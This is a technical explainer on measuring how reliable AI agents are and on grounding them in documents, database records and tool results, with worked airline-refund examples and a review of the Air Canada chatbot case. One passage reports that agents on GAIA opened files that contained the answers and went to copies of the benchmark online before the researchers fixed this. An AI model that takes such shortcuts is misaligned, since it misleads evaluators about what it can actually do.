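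The safety dimension has two metrics, compliance and harm severity, which feed the safety score formula in the previous section. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation of the agent's operating rules. Harm severity is 1 minus the average severity among tasks with a violation, counting only the worst violation in each. GPT-4o grades the traces, so its grading errors carry over into the score.

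The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier metric. The Brier metric isn't entirely independent of raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics that way. An agent that always reports its average success rate as its confidence, but can't tell which tasks it will fail, gets a Brier metric of 0.75 if it succeeds half the time and 0.95 if it succeeds 95% of the time.

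### What the Princeton experiment found

The final version of the study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. They ran every task five times. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each request, with typos and abbreviations, and changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". In further runs, they gave each tool call a 20% chance of a fault, most often a timeout or a server error.

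Reliability improved only slightly over the two years, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA, while accuracy climbed steadily. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied widely, especially on GAIA.

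Most models scored close to 1 for robustness to faults and to format changes, but their scores varied much more when the request was reworded. Rabanser and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a broken tool seems a bigger problem than a typo. The fault test may have been mild. In their published pseudocode, the software around a faulty tool retries up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovering, before it returns an error. If the tests ran that way, the agent saw a fault in only about 2% of its calls (a fault rate of 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

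Newer models are better calibrated, particularly Claude models. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models are worse than their predecessors. Even on τ-bench, for most models, setting aside the tasks with the lowest confidence worked no better than setting aside tasks at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. If an agent is well calibrated but discriminates poorly, the airline can estimate roughly how many refunds it will get wrong but not which ones. The newest models also broke rules less often.

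The team also had to correct its formula for outcome consistency. The original formula divided the variance of the runs by the largest variance possible at that success rate and subtracted the result from 1, but it calculated the two variances differently. With five runs, the ratio came to 1.25 whenever the runs disagreed, so the score was negative and the software rounded it up to 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore scored the same as one that succeeded about half the time. Four readers independently noticed the mistake. Under the corrected formula, four successes out of five score 0.36.

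The corrected score has a smaller quirk, because it describes the observed runs rather than estimating the agent's true success rate. An agent that succeeds half the time will score 0.2 on average in a five-run test and never 0, because five runs can't split evenly. Similarly, the second of the airline's two agents would score about 0.23 on average in a five-run test, although its true value is 0.04. Scores from tests with different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

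An earlier audit had found mistakes, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks, so the team dropped those 24. Predictability and safety scores then rose for almost every agent, but consistency and robustness didn't reliably improve. The rise in predictability makes sense, since an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Agents working on GAIA could open a file that contained the correct answer to the task. The paths of attached files also included the benchmark's name, and agents often went straight to websites that host copies of GAIA. The team fixed all three problems before the final tests. It also repaired a fault that had made agents fail every task with an Excel spreadsheet. Those failures would have counted as perfectly consistent behaviour.

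Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that they tried only one harness per benchmark, and that running agents at temperature zero may make them look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. The newest model they tested is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026. The study doesn't cover Claude Opus 4.8 or the leading models of late 2026, which include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

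### How much of a score is chance

With only 26 airline tasks, luck can move a score a long way. Milletarì and Kundu separate two sources of uncertainty. One is noise between runs of the same task. The other is the choice of tasks, since a different 26 might have been easier or harder. If a benchmark has M tasks with N runs each, and ρ is the agent's true success rate on a task, the variance of its average score is

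Var = (τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)] / N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of ρ between tasks, and E[ρ(1 − ρ)] is the average noise of a single run. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

The two agents with 60% success are the extreme cases. The first gets the same result every time it runs a given task, so all the uncertainty in its success rate comes from the choice of tasks. The second finds every task equally hard, and its uncertainty comes only from variation between runs. With 26 tasks and five runs each, the standard error (the square root of the variance) is 9.6 percentage points for the first agent and 4.3 for the second. The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one, so the first agent's 60% could easily be 45% or 75% on a wider range of requests. Running each task 100 times would reduce the second agent's standard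 error to about 1 point but leave the first agent's unchanged.

A common mistake is to treat every run as a separate task. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found that this gave a standard error of 2.5 points when the correct figure was 7.3. The larger figure applies if the airline wants to know how the agent will do on next year's requests. If it cares only about these 20 tasks, only the noise between runs matters. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the real work, but benchmark designers usually pick them by hand, and adding more runs doesn't correct for an unrepresentative selection.

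Comparing two versions of an agent is easier, because both can attempt the same tasks. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues count the tasks that only the new version solves on every run (b) and the tasks that only the old version does (c). They then calculate McNemar's test statistic, (b − c)² / (b + c). This leaves out tasks on which the two versions agree, which removes much of the uncertainty about which tasks were hard. The number of regressions (c) is also useful by itself, because an average can rise while some customers get worse service.

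Rare failures need a different calculation. If an agent's failure rate is f, the probability of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when f is about 3/n. After n runs without a failure, a developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. After 300 such runs, the rate could still be 1%. To show that double payments happen in fewer than one refund in 1,000, the airline would need about 3,000 refunds with no double payment, and those refunds would have to resemble real ones, including some with lost replies. For very small samples, 3/n overestimates the upper limit, but the exact limit is still high, at 45% after five successes in five runs.

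### Tool calls, unclear requests and stress

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, studied where runs diverge by giving six models 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting, and running each task ten times. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models. On average, the order of tools was 87% similar between runs, but their inputs were only 69% similar. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. A test that requires an agent's wording to match a reference answer exactly would therefore usually fail, even when the agent had done the job.

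Agents succeeded 90.2% of the time where the order in which they called tools was most stable, and 61.2% where it was less stable. Variation in the inputs had no significant relation to success. Yagubyan concludes that the stability of tool order can stand in for reliability when nobody has labelled the right answers. An unstable order is a useful warning sign, but easy tasks probably have both stable sequences and high success rates, so the link may not be causal. Many of the input differences were harmless, like "Alice" and "alice" in a search that ignores capitals, so the finding about inputs shouldn't be applied to refunds. With a payment tool, a different amount is a different outcome, and wrong inputs were a common cause of failure in τ-bench. Yagubyan also tested older models, at temperature 1.

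Unclear requests made agents less consistent. In Yagubyan's tests, the similarity of inputs fell from 72% on clear tasks to 52% on deliberately vague ones. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote desktop tasks to make the criteria for success explicit, and pass^3 rose from 45.4% to 57.6% for GPT-5 and from 61.2% to 67.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Some apparent unreliability thus comes from the agent guessing differently each time at what the user wants. These gains are probably a best case, because the researchers took the missing details from the grading scripts, which ordinary users don't have. In another experiment, a simulated user told the agent what was wrong after a failure and let it try again, up to five times. This raised pass^3 for GPT-5 to 63.2%, compared with 55.7% when the agent learned only that it had failed.

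*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) measures pass^k as a function of the number of repeats, the amount of rewording and the rate of faults. Combining these is useful because an agent that copes with a timeout or a muddled request alone may not cope with both together. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% on the original requests to 88.1% on the most heavily reworded ones. Those versions also contained irrelevant details and corrections halfway through, so they tested more than a change of wording.

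These results come from a small number of runs, however. The drop reflects a rise from 5 failures in 160 runs to 19, and all the runs came from the same 20 tasks, with two runs per setting. Gupta also reports that rate limits, where a tool temporarily refuses further calls, did the most damage. Their success rate was 2.5 percentage points lower than that for a mixture of faults, but with 80 runs for each type of fault, that is a difference of two runs. An agent that simply retried recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that stopped to reflect on its failures recovered from 35 of 52. The simpler design may be better, but a gap of that size could also be due to chance.

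### Will better models be enough?

The Princeton results suggest that better models alone do not make agents reliable, so much of this measurement may remain necessary. On the leaderboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. In its latest update, Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate on GAIA than the models they replaced but no more reliable.

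Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection in principle. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent. But current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and they expect this to remain true for the foreseeable future because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Meanwhile, two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)². At 60% accuracy the minimum is 0.04, so accuracy barely constrains consistency, but the minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Capability therefore guarantees consistency only when accuracy is high. The argument that benchmarks keep getting harder is weaker for a company with a fixed job to do, because tasks such as refund requests don't get harder as models improve. An airline may reach 99% on them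 long before anyone reaches it on GAIA.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that a stronger model can make agents much more reliable. The study had agents diagnose 90 failures in online services by searching logs and performance data for the component at fault. It ran two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and the stronger GPT-6.1 Sol, three times on each case in two harnesses. The share of cases solved on some runs but not all three was 32% to 36% with Luna and 7% to 8% with Sol. The share solved at least once was only 2 to 7 points higher with Sol, so its advantage came mostly from solving every time the cases that Luna solved only sometimes. Giving either model more reasoning effort added only 2 to 4 points of accuracy and took 1.5 to 4 times as long.

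By the Princeton formula, these figures give an outcome consistency of about 0.7 for Luna and 0.93 for Sol, though three runs make an agent look more consistent than five would. Sol's average success rate of between 84% and 87% would by itself guarantee a consistency of only about 0.5. Sol scored higher because it mostly failed the same cases each time.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Outcome consistency counts repeated failure the same as repeated success, so an agent that improves from 20% to 80% on every task scores 0.36 both before and after, even though its pass^5 rises from 0.03% to 33%. On the leaderboard, the agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80, mostly because it fails consistently, and one with 79.1% accuracy scores 0.81. The Princeton study starts from weak models, so some of the apparent lag comes from this property of the measure. Luna already solved about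 two thirds of the cases on an average run, and from there further progress tends to reduce disagreement between runs.

But Bi and colleagues tested a claim too narrow to fully support the objection. They used one kind of task, in which the agents only read data and named a culprit. They didn't reword the requests, break the tools or ask the agents how confident they were. The Princeton team found some of the least dependable progress in discrimination and sensitivity to wording, and better results on repeated, identical inputs are weak evidence of progress in either.

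A model's average success rate can rise even if it solves few new tasks. Milletarì and Kundu compared an openly available model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after further training by trial and error on business tasks. Its average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points in all five areas of business they tested. Yet with 20 attempts per task, the two versions solved almost the same share of tasks at least once. The training had mainly made the model more dependable on tasks it could already do, and this gain came from practice on that kind of work, not from a larger or newer model. In banking support, success rates rose on 69 tasks but fell on 28.

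Better models will probably remove most of the ordinary inconsistency in well-defined jobs such as refunds, and the jump from Luna to Sol suggests this could happen quickly. The same may not be true of rare, expensive failures. An agent that handles 99.9% of refunds correctly still gets ten wrong in every 10,000, and the better the agent, the more runs it takes to find out how often it fails.

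## Grounding an agent in documents, records and observed results

Grounding works differently for different kinds of data, and an agent needs three kinds to handle a single refund. The refund policy is a document, so the agent has to search for the right passage and read it. The customer's booking is a structured record, meaning a database entry with fixed fields such as fare and status, so the agent has to run a query. To find out whether the refund has gone out, the agent has to check the current state of the payment system after it acts.

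### Searching documents

The basic method for document search is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software finds passages related to the question and adds them to the context window, and the model answers from them. Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question.

The software first splits the documents into chunks, often of a few hundred words each. A careless split can change what a passage means. Suppose the airline's policy offers refunds for cancelled flights in one chunk and excludes tickets from travel agencies in the next. An agent that retrieves only the first chunk will wrongly promise refunds to customers who booked through travel agencies. Developers reduce this risk by splitting at headings, letting neighbouring chunks overlap, and attaching the document's title and date to every chunk.

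The next step is indexing. A keyword index lists the chunks that contain each word. A vector index stores an embedding of each chunk. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a separate model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Keyword search scores each chunk by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. In a simple version,

weight of a word = ln(N / n)

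where N is the number of chunks and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 10,000 chunks, "refund" might appear in 2,000 and get a weight of 1.6, while "bereavement" might appear in 10 and get 6.9. The most common formula, BM25, also considers how often the word occurs in the chunk and how long the chunk is.

Vector search calculates an embedding of the query and looks for chunks whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction:

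similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

where q and d are the embeddings of the query and the chunk. It can match "my gran died, can I get money off?" with a passage about bereavement fares that shares none of the important words. Keyword search would probably miss that passage, but it is better at finding exact strings such as fare codes. Many systems run both and merge the results.

These rankings are rough because the software indexed each chunk independently of the question. A reranker is a slower model that reads the question and a chunk together. It might rescore the best 50 chunks and pass on the top five. The language model may still receive too little text. In *A-RAG* (2026), the keyword tool returns only short snippets, and the tool's description includes an instruction to open the full chunk before answering. Otherwise the agent could easily miss an exception in the sentence after the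 snippet.

Simpler search methods sometimes work better than vector search. Sen, Kasturi and Lumer (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared vector search with grep, a decades-old command that finds exact text, on 116 questions about past conversations. Agents were generally more accurate with grep, though their scores also depended strongly on the harness. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) enlarged a collection from about 100,000 documents to almost 9.8 million. Keyword search improved, probably because a larger collection gives a better estimate of how rare each word is. Vector search got worse, and one agent's accuracy with it fell from 10.4% to 7.1%. However, the ranking of the search methods stayed the same, so neither study is a reason to drop vector search without testing it on one's own documents.

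### One search or many

Basic RAG searches once, using the user's question as the query. An agent can search, read the results and search again, which is known as agentic search. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of factual accuracy tests from Google, includes a question that shows why this helps: which film by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first? The agent has to find out who created the series, list that person's films and compare their release dates. A single search using the question as the query would mostly return pages about *The Sopranos*. The models in this test made between three and five searches per question on average.

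In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), successful agents differ from others by basing new queries on what they have just found, rephrasing queries until they find something useful, and breaking complex questions into simpler ones.

Letting an agent search repeatedly can greatly improve its results. *AgenticRAG* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on finding documents that take some reasoning to connect to the question. Recall@1, the share of the relevant material that is ranked first, was 8.4% with a single search and 49.6% with repeated searches, which used 2.6 times as many tokens. Letting the agent send several queries at once cut the average number of tool calls from 6.8 to 4.8 with similar recall.

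In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, however, a standard search took 0.67 seconds, while an agent took 107 seconds and used about 764,000 input tokens per question. A wait of 107 seconds is too long for a customer in a chat window asking whether an airline refunds seat fees. A sensible design would search once for routine questions and let the agent continue only if the results don't contain the answer.

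Developers may also need to change the search software. *Agentic-R* (2026) found that retrievers tuned for basic RAG didn't consistently beat general-purpose ones when an agent did the searching. One likely reason is that the tuned retrievers were trained on users' questions, which differ from the queries agents write.

### A valid query can answer the wrong question

To look up or total records, an agent should query the database, usually in a language called SQL. Document search does these jobs poorly. Vector search would treat bookings for 14 and 21 November as almost identical, and it can't add up a thousand refunds.

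The database will reject a query with a syntax error, but it can't tell whether a valid query matches what the user meant. Suppose a manager asks, "How much did we refund in November for flights we cancelled?" The agent writes:

```
SELECT SUM(refunds.amount)
FROM refunds
JOIN flights ON flights.booking_id = refunds.booking_id
WHERE flights.status = 'cancelled'
  AND flights.flight_date BETWEEN '2026-11-01' AND '2026-11-30'
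```

The database contains three relevant bookings:

| Booking | Refund | Cancelled flights in November | Who cancelled | Month of refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $455 | 1 | The airline | November |
| B | $600 | 2 | The airline | November |
| C | $200 | 1 | The customer | December |

The query returns $1,855, but the correct answer is $1,055. The JOIN command pairs each refund with every cancelled flight in the booking, so it counts booking B's $600 twice. The query also includes booking C because it covers cancellations by customers and uses the flight date instead of the refund date. The number comes entirely from real data, so an agent can be grounded in the database and still mislead the manager.

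The best protection is to define business terms in advance. The airline could define "airline-caused refunds" as the sum of all refunds with the reason code "airline_cancelled", counting each refund once and using its payment date. Engineers call a collection of such definitions a semantic layer. The agent then only has to choose the term and the month, and ordinary software writes the query. For questions that nobody anticipated, the agent can write its own query, but it should state how it interpreted the question so that the manager can spot a wrong assumption.

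Definitions don't help if the records are a mess. Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, argues that successful agents often depend on data work that companies did earlier. The Dutch retailer HEMA maintained a catalogue of its internal services for years before building an assistant that relied on the catalogue. The football club Tottenham Hotspur spent about two years consolidating customer records and replacing fragmented systems before launching an agent for fans. These examples are plausible but weak evidence. Lorica notes that most of the published results come from vendors or the companies themselves, and doesn't estimate how much the earlier work contributed.

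### Reading back what an action did

When an agent queries a database, the result shows what the database contained at that moment. Once the agent acts, that information may be out of date, so the agent has to check again. A coding agent does this when it runs a program's tests before reporting that it has fixed a bug.

A tool's reply isn't always enough to show that an action succeeded. Wang and colleagues distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from information that merely influences it. If the payment tool replies "request accepted", that is evidence that the payment system received the request. It doesn't show that the customer has been paid, although it may well lead the agent to write that she has. When the agent looks up the refund, it should search by the refund's identifier and check that the amount and recipient match what it intended. If the status is "pending", the agent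 should say so in its message.

Reading back can also mislead, because large systems often keep several copies of their data and a copy may take a few seconds to update. An agent that reads a copy before it updates will see no refund and may pay again. It should treat a missing refund as unresolved, wait, and check again before it retries.

The booking can also change before the agent acts. While the customer is typing, an employee may issue the same refund by phone. Checking the booking just before payment makes a duplicate refund less likely, but the booking can still change in the moment between the check and the payment. The payment system can prevent this by giving each booking a version number that goes up with every change, and rejecting any payment request with an old number.

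### Evidence that is missing and evidence that is ignored

When a grounded agent gives a wrong answer, either the evidence never reached the context window or the model had it and didn't follow it. Better search helps only with missing evidence.

Suppose the airline's agent finds the right policy passage for 90% of questions and answers 95% of those correctly. For the other 10%, it guesses or relies on its training and answers 30% correctly.

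| | Share of questions | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence found | 90% | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| Evidence missing | 10% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| Total | 100% | 88.5% | 11.5% |

Missing evidence affects only a tenth of the questions but causes about 60% of the errors. Halving the number of failed searches would reduce errors from 11.5% to 8.25%, while halving the errors the model makes when it has the evidence would reduce them to 9.25%. With other numbers, the second change could help more, so a developer should measure both kinds of failure before deciding what to fix.

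Giving the model the correct evidence directly is one way to separate the two failures. The agent in *AgenticRAG* correctly answered 92% of questions about companies' financial filings when it searched for itself and 94% when it received the right evidence. Perfect search would therefore have removed only about two of its eight percentage points of error.

Finding evidence and following it are also separate skills in the FACTS tests. In the Search test, a model answers difficult questions and can look things up on the web. The Grounding test measures whether a model's long answer stays faithful to a document it was given. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors on Search than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Cheng and colleagues show that it scored lower on Grounding, at 69.0% against 74.2%. OpenAI's o3 scored 74.8% on Search and only 36.2% on Grounding. These results are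 a year old, and Search scores have since risen. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 85.6% by March 2026, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Even so, a developer shouldn't assume that a model that searches well will also stick to what it finds.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial RAG tools for legal research on 202 questions. The tools' makers had advertised them as avoiding or eliminating hallucinations. The researchers registered their questions in advance and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it.

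| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without access to a legal database, so retrieval helped. Poor retrieval still contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from Westlaw, where reasoning errors contributed to 61%. Westlaw's tool often found a relevant case and then misdescribed it, sometimes stating the opposite of what the court had decided.

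These figures shouldn't be taken as error rates for today's products. The tests ran from March to May 2024, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that they appear to cover older versions. The questions were also deliberately hard. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) tested three other legal products and ChatGPT on 200 questions from law firms. The legal products were accurate 78% to 81% of the time and ChatGPT 80%. The AI products scored 74% to 78% on a combined measure of accuracy, sources and presentation, while lawyers working without generative AI scored 69%. The study didn't test Westlaw or Lexis, and vendors could withdraw before publication, so it can't show whether the tools from 2024 have improved.

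### Declining to answer

An agent that lacks evidence can search again, ask the user, pass the question to a person, or say that it doesn't know. If the airline's agent declines 80% of the questions for which it found no evidence, it declines 8% of all questions. It still answers the other 2% without evidence, and its wrong answers to these make up 1.4% of all questions. Its total error rate falls from 11.5% to 5.9%, while its share of right answers falls only from 88.5% to 86.1%.

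This calculation assumes that the agent always answers when it has the evidence. If it declined 5% of those questions, another 4.5% of customers would get no answer, and nearly all of them would have received a correct one. The error rate would barely change, at about 5.7%. Declining is useful only if the agent can tell when its evidence is insufficient.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient for a question if it contains enough information to give a definite, plausible answer. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is on topic but insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The definition doesn't require the information to be true, so a sufficient context can still be wrong, and software can apply the test without knowing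 the correct answer. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro applied it to 115 difficult examples, it agreed with human labels on 93% of them.

Models declined fewer questions when they were given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. Much of this drop is desirable, because the models now had evidence for many of the questions. But they also often gave wrong answers when the retrieved text was insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any retrieved text at all may make a model overconfident.

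An agent that declines whenever its context is insufficient will lose some correct answers. Leading models were right 35% to 62% of the time in those cases, because they had learned the answer in training, guessed correctly or combined a partial clue with what they had learned. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence and had the model decline only when the combined score fell below a threshold. The largest gain in the share of correct answers among those given was 2% to 10%, depending on the model. Training models to write "I don't know" worked less well, and they still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

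For general trivia, a correct guess is as useful as a correct answer drawn from a document. An airline's agent has more reason to decline to answer when no document supports its answer, because the airline may have to justify a refund later and would need a source to do so.

How often an agent should decline to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On FACTS Search, Gemini 3 Pro answered 83.8% of questions correctly, declined 4.4% and got about 12% wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered 69.8% correctly, declined 22.2% and got 8% wrong. If declining does neither good nor harm, Claude is the better choice once a wrong answer does more than about 3.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Ranking models by accuracy alone favours guessing. The legal test by Vals AI had a similar problem. When ChatGPT couldn't find a judgment or law, it answered from its training data instead,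 and sometimes received partial credit.

### Holding an answer to its sources

Citations let readers check an answer, but a real citation doesn't make the answer true. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case with a real citation. By some vendors' standards, this citation was free of hallucination because it linked to an existing document.

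Magesh and colleagues grade correctness and groundedness separately. A correct answer is grounded if valid sources support its main claims, ungrounded if it cites nothing, and misgrounded if its sources don't support it. A misgrounded answer is more dangerous than an ungrounded one because it looks as if someone has already checked it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a source must also support the claim for the relevant place, date and type of court. Similarly, an airline's policy for flights within Canada doesn't justify a refund on a flight to Denver.

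A stricter method uses software, often another language model, to split an answer into separate claims and compare each with the evidence. Suppose the airline's agent drafts this message: "Because we cancelled your flight, we will refund your fare and seat fee, $455 in total, within five days."

| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The airline cancelled the flight | Booking record | Supported |
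| The refund covers the fare and the seat fee | Refund policy | Supported |
| The total is $455 | Refund calculator | Supported |
| The money will arrive within five days | None | Unsupported |

The agent can then look up the payment time or delete the promise. A check of the whole message might have missed the promise, because most of the message is right.

Grounding matters most for long answers. If each claim has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with five claims is entirely right 90% of the time, but one with 20 claims only 67%. Magesh and colleagues suggest that length partly explains Westlaw's high hallucination rate, since its answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

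Automated checkers also make mistakes. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, inserted citation errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked five models to find them. An agent built on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. The F1 score combines recall, the share of errors found, with precision, the share of warnings that are correct:

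F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so more than half of its warnings were false alarms. It also needed about 15 steps per excerpt. A checker like this is useful for telling a lawyer where to look but would be a nuisance if it blocked every answer it flagged. The airline's task is easier because the checker can compare a claim with the passage the agent retrieved instead of searching all of case law.

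Better models haven't removed the need for such checks in law. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites research in which the rate of made-up citations didn't consistently fall over eight generations of ChatGPT models. It also cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker suggests that many people still file documents without reading the sources. It doesn't show that models are getting worse, because some of the growth must come from wider use of AI.

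### Old and conflicting sources

An answer can match its source and still be wrong because the source is out of date. Lexis+ AI described a rule about car searches as good law and cited the case that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the model used such cases and the software then hid the citations because the cases were marked as overruled. If so, a feature meant to protect lawyers removed the citations they needed to notice the mistake.

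A search engine on its own may return the wrong version of a refund policy, because two versions may differ only in a number and so score almost the same for any query. The airline should remove old versions from the main index, or label each version with the dates and routes it covers and filter by those labels before searching. The newest version isn't always the right one. If the policy changed on 1 November, the old rules may still apply to a ticket bought in October.

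When current sources conflict, the agent needs a rule for which one takes priority, for example that the published conditions of carriage override a help page. If no rule settles the conflict, the agent should show both passages to an employee instead of choosing the one that reads better. Someone also has to correct the wrong source, or the agent will face the same conflict again.

### The Air Canada case

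*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows what can happen when two sources conflict and nobody notices.

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page stating that customers could not apply after travelling.

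Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule about applying after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the discount on 17 November. After months of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

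Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was simply part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also relied on its contract terms but never supplied the relevant text.

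Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. He ordered it to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages are probably $10 too low, because the decision gives the total of the two ticket prices as $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36.

*A Word of Caution*, by the Canadian law firm McMillan, points out that the decision doesn't make clear whether the chatbot used AI, though people often cite the case as an example of AI hallucination. The conversation took place about three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so an employee may have scripted the chatbot's reply. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often language models invent policies.

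The case is more useful as a lesson about citations, because the chatbot linked to the correct page and the airline still lost. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the website more than another, or have to check one against the other. A company that deploys an agent should assume it has to do this checking itself. Comparing the chatbot's reply with the linked page would have exposed the contradiction before any customer relied on it.

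### Do long context windows make retrieval unnecessary?

Some models now accept a million tokens or more, equivalent to several long books. A developer could therefore put every document into the context window and avoid the risk of a search missing the right passage.

Giving the model the whole collection is often the best design when the collection is small and stable. Suppose the airline's refund manual has 30,000 tokens. If the model receives it at each of five steps, that adds 150,000 input tokens. The search agent in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* used about five times as many for an average question. An elaborate search system for one manual may add cost and a new way to fail.

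However, supplying the text solves only the problem of missing evidence, and a model can still answer unfaithfully with the right document in its context window. In the FACTS Grounding test, models received the whole document, up to 32,000 tokens, and the best score was 74.2%. Length isn't the only difficulty, since the models that Joren and colleagues tested made mistakes with sufficient contexts of at most 6,000 tokens. FACTS Grounding didn't compare supplying the whole document with search, so it doesn't prove that search would do better.

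Cost becomes a problem as the collection grows. An agent that rereads a million tokens of documents at each of ten steps would use ten million tokens of input for a single customer. Providers can lower this cost by reusing earlier processing, but some collections still won't fit in the model's context window. The 100,000 documents in the original *BrowseComp-Plus* collection would total 50 million tokens even at only 500 tokens each.

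Loading everything in advance doesn't work for records and observed results. The airline shouldn't load other passengers' bookings into a customer's conversation, however large the context window is. A copy of a booking can also go out of date any time after the agent receives it, and no document loaded in advance can show whether a refund the agent just issued went through.

Long context windows are therefore more likely to change document search than to replace it. When windows were small, a search system had to pick out a few short passages and risk cutting off an exception. Now it can find the three or four most relevant documents and give the model the full text of each.

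## Designing tools that a model uses correctly

A grounded agent gets its facts by calling tools, so even when the data is right, it can call the wrong tool or fill in an input badly. One reason is that the model never receives a tool's code, only its name, its description and an input schema, a formal list of the inputs with their types and permitted values. If the airline's refund calculator leaves out bag fees, the model can't take that into account unless the description mentions it.

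### One call from start to finish

The airline might define its calculator like this:

```
name: calculate_refund
description: Calculates the refund due on one cancelled booking,
  including seat fees but not bag fees. Does not pay anything.
inputs:
  booking_id    text, required, for example "KX4T9P"
  reason_code   required, "airline_cancelled" or "customer_cancelled"
```

When a customer asks for her money back, the model first has to select this tool. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* explains that Claude decides when to call a tool from the user's request and the tool's description. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, describe the choice as picking the tool t that maximises

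P(t | q, nameₜ, descriptionₜ, schemaₜ)

where q is the request. This is a simplification, because a model's choices are partly random. But the tool's code appears nowhere in the formula, so two tools that do exactly the same job can have very different chances of selection.

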